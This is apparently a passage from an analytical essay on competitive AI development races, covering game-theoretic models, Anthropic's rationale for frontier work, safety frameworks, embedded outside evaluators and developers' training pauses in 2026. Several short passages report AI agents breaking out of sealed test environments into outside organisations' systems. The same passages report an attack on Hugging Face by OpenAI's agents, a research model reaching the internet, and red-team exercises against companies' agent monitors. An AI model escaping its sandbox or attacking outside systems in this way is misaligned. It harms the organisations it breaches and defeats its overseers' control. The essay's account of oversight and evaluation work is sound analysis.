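### What later models change

Later researchers changed who suffers from a disaster in their models. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful companies spend more and move more slowly, but the risk falls only on companies that skip precautions. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), companies also share the market in each round in proportion to their speed, so a company that moves one and a half times as fast as its careful rival would take 60 percent of the market.

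*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game with definite payoffs. In each round, two careful companies earn 1.0 each and two careless ones earn 2.0 each. If only one is careless, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. A careless company therefore earns more in every round, whatever its rival does. A company's only reason to be careful is that its own risk builds up over the race, so it may protect itself but has no reason to protect anyone else.

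The risk of a shared disaster does not necessarily make developers more restrained. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the catastrophe does not affect players' decisions about whether to move first, because it would hurt them just as much if a rival caused it.

Whether that holds depends on whether a company can reduce the danger by slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a case in which it can. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, and each can see what the other is doing. (The speed-limit model, which Koh also co-wrote, had only one firm.) Knowledge of how to make AI safe grows at a steady rate, a fraction *g* of full speed. A disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.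 A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate *β* as its rival's capability rises.

In the simplest version, the risk is constant whenever the leading firm is past the safe level. For illustration, let *α* be 0.6, *β* 0.4 and *g* 0.5, with time in years. If both firms race instead of keeping to the safe pace, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), or 10 percentage points a year. They will race if the risk of disaster is lower than 10 percent a year. If the rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, or 30 points of growth a year. Once the risk exceeds 30 percent a year, a leading firm gains by slowing at least briefly even if its rival never does, so the firms will no longer race without restriction.

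Between 10 and 30 percent, both racing and pacing are stable. Both firms would prefer to go slowly together, but neither can bring that about alone, because the reward for slowing down depends on how the other responds. In one example, a firm with a small lead keeps to the safe pace while its rival races and catches up. The leader has given up its advantage for a brief period of safety and ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. Even this small loss is enough to deter a company that cares only about profit.

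Two well-informed firms might race at an annual risk of up to 10 percent because they count only their own lost profits. The 10 percent figure depends on numbers chosen for illustration. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would restrain themselves more readily if they also counted some of the public's losses.

Fudenberg and Koh's result on secrecy seems to contradict Armstrong's. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival notices, so it is more tempted to cheat and pacing is harder to sustain. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once and can use information only to learn how close their rivals are. Firms that compete repeatedly can also use it to check that the others have slowed down. AI companies release several models a year and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption of repeated competition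 is more realistic, and openness about unreleased models probably helps.

Faster safety research also makes a slowdown easier for everyone to accept. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the illustration, the two thresholds fall from 10 and 30 percent to 5 and 15 percent. Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety research as fixed, but a real developer can raise it without first slowing down itself, by publishing a method that others use. However, in a version of the model where the danger grows with the distance past the safe level, racing remains a possible outcome no matter how fast safety research goes.

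Other models broadly support Armstrong's conclusions about the number of rivals and how much they mind losing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) gives the loser of a safe race a payoff of 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, so coming second is nearly as good as winning when *W* is small. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium.

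*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the assumption that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. A country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, and it may overestimate what it would gain by winning. This is a fair criticism of models in which the rival's behaviour is fixed, but it does not help much when the rival has already decided to race.

### When cooperation is easier

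Askell and colleagues identify five things that make a company more willing to stay careful. It helps if the company trusts its rivals to be careful too, if all of them gain a lot when everyone is careful, and if all of them lose a lot when nobody is. It also helps if a company loses little by being the only careful one, and gains little by being the only careless one.

Suppose two companies earn 10 each if both are careful and 4 each if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 2 and the other earns 12. Each company then earns more by being careless whatever its rival does, so trusting the rival to be careful doesn't change the better choice. Now suppose customers punish carelessness, so that a company that is careless alone earns 8 instead of 12. Being careful becomes the better choice if the company thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be careful too. If a company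 that is careful alone also earns 3 instead of 2, that threshold falls to about 33 percent.

In a close race, a small cut in safety may decide who wins. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, cite the company's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. The other project would then lose less by being careful. But OpenAI itself judges which projects deserve help, and nobody else can enforce the promise.

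Competition between real companies is more complicated than a single choice to cooperate or defect. A company may cut its safety work without meaning to, or be unable to tell whether a rival has kept an agreement. But companies deal with one another repeatedly, which gives them time to build trust and to retaliate when one of them breaks it.

### Evidence from companies and experts

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) offers some evidence about whether competition weakens safety work. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, searching company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work for signs that ethics and safety staff could delay or change a decision. All four companies had published principles and set up some kind of review, but the reviewers mostly had an advisory role, and faster release cycles left them less time. Frimpong calls this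 "ethics suppression", meaning that oversight still exists but no longer has much influence.

The pattern is plausible, but the study's design cannot show that competition caused it. Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had public disputes over ethics, and did not compare them with companies that faced little competition. A single researcher interpreted all the documents, without interviews or internal records. Much of the evidence about Google concerns disputes over its ethics researchers, and the reports Frimpong cites on those disputes date from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT started the current race. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft, and inferred a risk to its oversight largely from its rapid release of AI products. The study provides stronger evidence that formal safeguards can lack authority than that competition took that authority away.

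In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The experts estimated how much harm each risk would do by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity, level with the highest scores in the study.

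On average, experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a five-year period (confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6 percent). With practical, affordable precautions, the figure fell to 7 percent. Saeri and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the fall was this large because experts think races are fairly easy to control or because the risks that started high generally fell furthest.

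These are opinions about the future, not measurements of what competition has done. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and each rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so they may well be more worried than other experts. The study also defined catastrophe broadly, counting either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats races as making every other risk worse. If that is right, the 16.6 percent overlaps with the participants' estimates for cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities, and the figures should not be added together.

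The experts in the study also rated users and the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but developers as only moderately to highly vulnerable. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, assumed in their model that a disaster would be the worst possible outcome for every team. If developers expect to escape the worst of a disaster, they have less reason to be careful than the teams in the model, and the race is more dangerous.

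### How much delay a lead can buy

A developer that wants to reduce the danger to the public has to consider its rival's model as well as its own. Suppose the danger comes from whichever company is first to build a powerful system. Let *p* be the chance that the careful developer is first, *c* the chance that its system causes a disaster, and *o* the chance that the rival's does. The total risk is

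*R* = *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*o*

Suppose the careful developer has a 50 percent chance of being first, and the risk is 10 percent if its system comes first and 20 percent if its rival's does. The total risk is 15 percent. A short delay for more safety work would cut the risk from its own system to 7 percent but lower its chance of being first to 45 percent, so the total would fall to 14.15 percent. A long delay would cut the risk from its own system to 4 percent but lower its chance of being first to 15 percent. The total would rise to 17.6 percent, even though the developer's own system would be much safer.

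The formula is easier to interpret when rearranged as *R* = *o* − *p*(*o* − *c*). The developer reduces the total below its rival's level by an amount equal to its chance of being first multiplied by its safety advantage. This reduction is 5 percentage points with no delay, 5.85 with the short delay and 2.4 with the long one. For the long delay to be worthwhile, the developer would need at least a 31 percent chance of being first. If its chance fell below 25 percent, even a perfectly safe system would not make up for the delay.

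So restraint helps only up to a point, and the size of the developer's lead largely determines where that point is.

### Replaceability

The fact that a rival will press ahead is not enough to show that restraint by one company is pointless. In the example, the rival presses ahead during the short delay, and the total risk still falls. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of the usual objection, that a rival will press ahead anyway, to Andreessen (2023), Aschenbrenner (2024) and Cowen (2026).

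The objection is that holding back reduces the developer's chance of being first by so much that *p*(*o* − *c*) does not grow. This can be true of a six-month delay but not a six-week one. A company that cites its rivals as a reason to do no extra safety work is claiming that even the shortest delay would do more harm than good, which is much harder to believe.

Many harms do not depend on which company is first, because several companies sell similar models at the same time. In these cases, replaceability is the share of the withdrawn activity that rivals take over. In the earlier example of a harmful feature, replaceability was 90 percent, so withdrawing the feature removes 10 percent of the harm if the rivals' versions do equal harm per user. If they do 20 percent more harm per user, total harm rises by 8 percent, since 0.9 × 1.2 is 1.08. Total harm stays the same if the rivals' versions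 do about 11 percent more harm per user.

The formula also treats the rival's risk as fixed, which it may not be. If the rival used the long delay to do more safety work and cut its risk from 20 percent to 15, the total would fall to 13.35 percent and the delay would be worthwhile. The rival might do this because its larger lead has relieved the pressure, as in Armstrong's model, or because customers have begun to expect better, as Anthropic hopes will happen in a "race to the top". But it might also keep up its pace because a third company is close behind.

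The objection is weakest when the developer has a real lead. If it starts with an 80 percent chance of being first, the total risk is 12 percent. If a long delay lowers that chance to 60 percent and its own risk to 4 percent, the total falls to 10.4 percent. But a company may not know how far ahead it is, because developers keep their best models private for a time.

Competitive pressure is also weaker when rivals' products are imperfect substitutes. A hospital that has spent a year fitting one company's model into its records system will not leave over a three-month delay. The entrenchment that makes AI hard to withdraw can protect a careful developer from losing customers, at least for a while. Rivals may also be unable to supply what the developer withholds if few companies have the skill or chips to build it.

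Some safety work wins customers. Businesses will pay for a model that does not delete their files or invent figures in their accounts, so a developer that prevents these faults may not fall behind its competitors. Businesses have less reason to pay for protecting other people. Askell and colleagues compare this problem to faulty brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as the car's buyers. A customer gains little from a model's refusal to help somebody else attack a hospital, so competing developers will tend to neglect that kind of safety.

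Finally, some safeguards cause little delay. If a developer can reduce its own risk from 10 percent to 8 without losing any time, the total in the original example falls from 15 percent to 14, even if the rival changes nothing. If the rival copies the safeguard and cuts its own risk from 20 percent to 18, the total falls to 13. Finding out why a finished model misbehaves can delay its release by months, and a developer acting alone can accept that delay only while it is far enough ahead.

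## The case for building carefully at the frontier

People who fear a race can choose not to join it. Amodei writes that when he began working on AI's risks in 2016, the "haunting question" was whether to work in the field at all. He decided to, because he thought the size of the danger depended on the choices of the people building AI. Anthropic grew out of that decision, and some of its critics think it should never have joined the race.

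### Three premises

Amodei does not set out his case formally, but it comes to this:

1. Other people will build powerful AI whether or not a careful developer joins them.
2. A careful developer at the frontier makes the outcome safer.
3. Its presence does not speed up the field enough to cancel that gain.

If all three are true, and the aim is to reduce the total danger, the careful developer should take part.

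The first premise is much weaker than technological determinism. It requires only that the other companies would carry on without this one, not that AI is inevitable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already at work when Anthropic started, so the premise was probably true of Anthropic. But each company can say the same about the others. If five companies go ahead because the other four would, all five are right about the others, partly because of their own decisions to go ahead. The premise can therefore justify one company's decision to join a race, but it is not an argument against a proposal that everyone slow down together. A company that relies on it should welcome such a proposal or give a separate reason for opposing it.

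Amodei also wrote, in September 2026, that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Humanity loses the benefits only if nobody builds AI, which contradicts the first premise, that rivals would build it anyway. If they would, the cures he hopes for would arrive without Anthropic, perhaps somewhat later, and Anthropic can take credit only for any time it saves. The remark about authoritarian powers fits the premise better, although if Anthropic alone had stayed out, the frontier would mostly have belonged to two other American companies.

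### Whether a careful developer makes the outcome safer

A developer can lower the total risk through its own models or by changing what its rivals do. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 20 percent without the careful developer. If it joins, it has a one in four chance of being the first to build the dangerous system, and its system would carry a 10 percent risk. The total falls to 17.5 percent. To bring the total down to 15 percent, the rivals would have to cut their risk from 20 percent to about 16.7 percent. If they changed nothing, the total would reach 15 percent only if the careful developer's system were perfectly safe. So a company with a modest share of the frontier has to rely heavily on its influence over the others to lower the total much.

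Outside evidence about Anthropic's care is fairly favourable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six areas. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and used more varied outside testers. The institute published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it has little reason to flatter an AI company.

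However, it graded practices such as transparency and governance, and nobody can yet measure the chance that a company's next model will cause a disaster. Anthropic's care also did not stop its Claude models from getting out of supposedly sealed test environments and into outside organisations' systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* discusses this episode alongside the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei says Anthropic's incidents were similar but less severe.

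### The race to the top

Amodei hopes to influence rivals through what he calls a race to the top, in which a developer presses others to match its safety practices by showing that they are possible and commercially viable. He is explicit that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Practices spread most directly through publication. Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025, it activated a set of safeguards that included these classifiers. Anthropic (2026) reports that some other companies now use similar filters against bioweapons, but it does not name the companies or show that they would not have adopted filters on their own.

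Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and a company that keeps losing them will want to know why. But this is Amodei's own account, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. A company can also be interested in a practice without adopting it.

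The recruits are also passing on a message at their new employer's request. thezvi likes the mechanism but worries that candidates might cite a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care about it. A rival's account of changing a policy after losing candidates would be much better evidence.

Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes a simple version in which customers complain about an untrustworthy model, its maker hurries to fix it, and once one company finds a fix, its competitors have to find one too. Nobody needs to set an example for this to work, but it works mainly for faults that customers notice and mind, so it does little to protect anyone else.

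Regulators can require other companies to do what one developer began voluntarily, even if those companies do not care about recruits or reputation. Amodei also expects the public to oversee AI better when companies publish detailed analyses of its risks. The history of safety frameworks is the clearest test of this kind of influence.

### Safety frameworks since 2023

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test its models for and what safeguards it will apply if a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In a later edition, Anthropic said it hoped the policy would serve as a prototype for other companies, and to a large extent it did. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for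 the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have done so and adds that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic does not deserve all the credit. METR's *Updates* shows that the nonprofit, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, published its own case for responsible scaling policies the same month, under its earlier name, ARC Evals. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* calls Anthropic's policy a likely catalyst for the others, but also mentions the Seoul commitments, in which many companies agreed to write something similar. Some of the 11 may have been responding to governments. But the governments may have asked for frameworks because Anthropic had shown what one looked like, which would mean Anthropic still had an indirect influence.

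Having a framework has not made every company careful. METR's list of companies with published frameworks includes Elon Musk's xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's index and received a failing grade. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France also received failing grades, though Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Competition can improve many companies' practices without getting all of them to adopt safe enough ones, which *Don't rely on a race to the top* calls the "adoption problem". If one reckless company can cause a disaster, better conduct by the others will not prevent it.

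Anthropic criticizes part of the record. It had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level of ability, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had reached that level. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't establish that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. Anthropic admits that its uncertainty gives it a weak case for asking others to act. It also says that government action has been slow.

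Bad examples can spread too. When Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause in February 2026, Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, thinks it will reduce risk, and he writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he hopes other companies will make similar changes.

In its revised policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a race to the top. They also point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and allow itself to relax them if competitors did not keep up. It now starts from weaker ones and will add stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. If every company followed that rule in a close race,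 none would be the first to add stronger safeguards. Anthropic keeps some safeguards whatever its rivals do, but the rule is odd for a company that hopes to lead by example.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

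Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Musk replied "Dario is right" but, according to Outlook India, did not outline a policy. Google DeepMind did not endorse a slowdown but launched an initiative in which evaluators test systems without knowing which company made them. At the end of the month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and leading AI executives, also called for independent evaluation, without specifying how it should work.

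OpenAI's same-day promise is the most striking evidence for the race to the top, because few practices have spread so fast. But the promise required nothing of OpenAI until it had to give outsiders access, and companies had already been doing that for some time. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described how the company used third parties to test its models and check its safety claims. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study.

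METR also spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, found several new weaknesses and published the results in March 2026. In October it published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. That sequence fits the idea that Anthropic goes first and others follow, although the attack on Hugging Face had in the meantime given OpenAI its own reasons for such an exercise.

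These arrangements were a considerable advance on METR's early work. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described that work as informal pilots without formal access commitments. Amodei was now offering a continuing presence inside the company and the job of checking its conduct.

### What the companies delivered

Both companies hesitated once they had to agree on terms. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had also endorsed editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. They feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.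 OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic's position then appears to have softened. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

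That comes fairly close to the promise, but only for METR. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers do narrow studies and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report, is in that tier. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter, mentioned in Tom's Guide, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

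OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer study planned for early 2027. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

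These are serious projects, but they are much narrower than what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

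METR said in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access as an employee studying similar questions, including access to training code. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's study would be more limited than METR had proposed.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but concludes that the access is nothing like an employee's. He also observes that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first task on Amodei's list. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. He has an obvious grievance, but he had also been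 OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

thezvi thinks Anthropic has also fallen short of the full promise, and he has an explanation that does not require bad faith. Even a company with no wrongdoing to hide has intellectual property to protect, so giving outsiders an employee's access is expensive and annoying.

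Anthropic's example probably influenced the timing of Altman's promise, but its effect on what OpenAI delivered is less clear. OpenAI was already under pressure over Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the assessors to its commitments under the White House Accord when it announced them, and thezvi notes that it did not mention Altman's pledge. The pledge still helped critics, because journalists and researchers could compare OpenAI's programme with its chief executive's own words, which is the kind of media pressure that a race to the top needs.

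Evaluators also have to worry about whether companies will invite them back. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack in six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. METR's access depends on the companies' consent, which they can withdraw without giving a reason. Money is not the source of the pressure, since METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for this work.

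### The cost of extra speed

Suppose again that the risk of disaster is 20 percent without the careful developer, and that the developer's safety work and influence would reduce it to 15 percent. Joining the field is worthwhile only if the extra speed the developer brings adds less than 5 percentage points to the risk.

A careful developer can speed up the field in several ways. Rivals rush to match its best models, investors see its revenue and decide the whole industry is worth more money, and the company uses its own AI to help build the next generation. Some of this acceleration would happen without the company, because many of its researchers would otherwise be doing similar work for competitors, so only the rest counts against it.

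How many months that remainder can be depends on how much danger each month adds. If powerful AI is half a point more dangerous for every month sooner it arrives, because people have had less time to prepare, the careful developer can bring it forward by up to ten months before doing more harm than good. If each month adds a full point, the limit is five months. Nobody knows how much danger a month adds or how many months Anthropic is responsible for.

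Amodei's recent argument for slowing down makes this objection harder for him to dismiss. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If so, any time already lost because of Anthropic's work mattered too.

He could reply that moving fast early on did little harm, for the same reason he thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. If every model arrives a year sooner, researchers still have just as long to study the capable ones. But governments have a year less to prepare.

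Amodei concedes part of the objection. He writes that the race to the top works better from the lead, because a leading company can pull the others up with more force, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Suppose a developer in third place lowers the risk by 4 points through its care and example, and raises it by 2 by speeding up the field. In first place it lowers the risk by 6 points and raises it by 5. Its net benefit falls from 2 points to 1, so it should take part but not try to lead. These numbers are invented, and others would favour leading, but the example shows that Anthropic needs a separate argument for being in front. Amodei says that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind, and thezvi uses this against him, since a company could then keep much of the influence without pushing the frontier forward.

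thezvi's deeper objection is that the best current practice is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei believes that careful choices can make the risks very small. If instead nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, the careful and the careless will fail at nearly the same rate. The careful developer might then reduce the risk only from 80 percent to 79, and it would take very little extra speed to cancel the benefit.

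A commenter on *When AI Builds Itself* similarly argues that someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain should stop racing, while someone who thinks it impossible should race. Between these extremes, the commenter writes, Anthropic's leaders can justify racing if they believe that they have better methods and care more than their rivals. Amodei's promise to stop if he came to think safe AI was impossible fits this reasoning, because Anthropic would then have no safety advantage to offset its speed.

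But every developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals. A company sees its own precautions in detail and its rivals' mostly from outside, so it can easily overrate the difference. The companies that overrate it most are also the most likely to start building at the frontier, much as, when fifty laboratories are each deciding whether to release a dangerous technology, the most optimistic one releases it.

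### Profit and sincerity

"Someone else would do it" is a common excuse for profitable conduct. Buying a stolen car is unacceptable even if another dealer would have bought it. Critics suspect that AI companies use the same excuse on a larger scale.

Anthropic's case for building frontier models depends on two claims, that rivals would build equally capable models almost as soon and that they would take less care. The second claim is needed because if a rival would do exactly the same thing in the same way, Anthropic would make no difference to the danger, and profit would be its only reason to take part. Both claims can be true, but the first becomes harder to believe as Anthropic moves ahead, because nobody else has yet built what it is building.

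Even then, a company that reduces the total danger remains responsible for the harm its own models cause. Amodei accepts much of this. According to thezvi, he wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation.

Anthropic has a financial interest in building AI, and has confidentially filed draft papers for a share listing. Outlook India found no evidence that Amodei timed his September essay with the listing in mind, but saw a tension between selling investors on ever more capable AI and warning that it is arriving too fast. None of this bears on whether the three premises are true, because a company's work at the frontier could make AI safer or more dangerous whatever its motives.

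A company's motives affect how far to trust claims that only it can check. Outsiders can count safety frameworks, but they have to take Amodei's word for what happened after recruits spoke to rival companies.

Some kinds of conduct would count against Anthropic's sincerity. One is keeping a safety method secret when rivals could use it and Anthropic would lose little by publishing it. Another is letting people think a commitment is firmer than it is. Williams and Freund say that many people took the original promise to pause as binding, although the policy contained an escape clause, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. A third is gagging evaluators. If Reuters' sources are right, Anthropic came close to doing so in early October, but it agreed to publication rights for METR within two weeks.

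It would be more telling if Anthropic opposed rules that bound every developer equally, because such rules would remove the competitive pressure it blames for its compromises. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic's support for regulation lagged behind what its own reasoning required. Amodei's November proposals, which include mandatory evaluators and limits on speed, partly answer that criticism. Anthropic would undo that answer if it lobbied to weaken a bill containing those measures. It would also do so by releasing a model with a known serious fault while comfortably ahead, since it could not then blame its rivals for the hurry.

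## What AI developers did when restraint was costly

In 2026 several AI developers held back models, paused training or moved staff from products to security. These decisions are better evidence than published principles of whether developers can steer AI, because each one put revenue or part of the developer's lead at risk. Showing that a developer changed its own conduct takes little evidence, showing that rivals matched it takes more, and showing that the whole field changed course takes much more.

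Most of the decisions affected either pretraining, in which a new model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data, or the reinforcement learning that follows.

| Developer and date | Choice | Trigger | Known cost | What rivals did | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards fell short | Fear of falling behind | None | OpenAI had added a similar exception in 2025 | The policy is public |
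| Anthropic, February to June | Held back its Mythos model | Danger to the public | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | No known match | Partial, since Anthropic announced the model in April |
| OpenAI, August | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and its largest run for a few weeks | Attack on Hugging Face; signs of dangerous hacking ability | "Great cost", without a figure | Anthropic disclosed a partial pause of its own | Of the attack, not the pause |
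| Anthropic, summer | Paused riskier training environments and new product features | Its models entered outside systems during tests | Delayed products, without a figure | OpenAI had its own pause | Anthropic's legal filing |
| Meta, by September | Delayed a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unknown | No known match | None known |
| OpenAI, September | Paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | A research model reached the internet | Lost training time | No known match | None known |
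| OpenAI, September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Sales of the new version | Google released four models from mid-October | Press reports |
| Anthropic, November | Delayed pretraining, paused general releases and began a 14-day wait | No incident, by its account | Up to six weeks of its lead | OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry | Its legal filing had mentioned the delay |

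### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic committed, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of dangerous ability. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Anthropic's main justification was that the danger depends on what all frontier developers do, and that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

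This is the argument from replaceability, which is a stronger excuse for avoiding a long pause than a short one. Dropping the pledge required no sacrifice from Anthropic and spared it a possible future one. It also removed a condition, published in advance, that outsiders could have held the company to. OpenAI had already given itself similar freedom. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 it changed its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

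Yet in the month it withdrew the pledge, Anthropic began holding back a model. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had withheld Mythos between February and June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post that quotes him, adds that in April Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous for the public, and that an unauthorised group gained access to it on the day of the announcement.

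Four months is far longer than any of the training pauses that followed. It also fits the models of races, in which a developer with a clear lead can wait without falling behind. But Amodei estimated the size of the lead himself, and the break-in suggests that a model withheld from customers may still reach other people.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. thezvi accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice in ways that are not obvious. Such pressures make most of the year's pauses hard to interpret, because a company whose models have just broken into someone else's computers has to satisfy lawyers, customers and regulators, and might pause even if it cared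 only about profit.

### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, its next model, might have hacking abilities at the "Critical" level of OpenAI's safety framework.

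OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Fortune (2026) reported the same day that smaller-scale training and work on customers' products continued.

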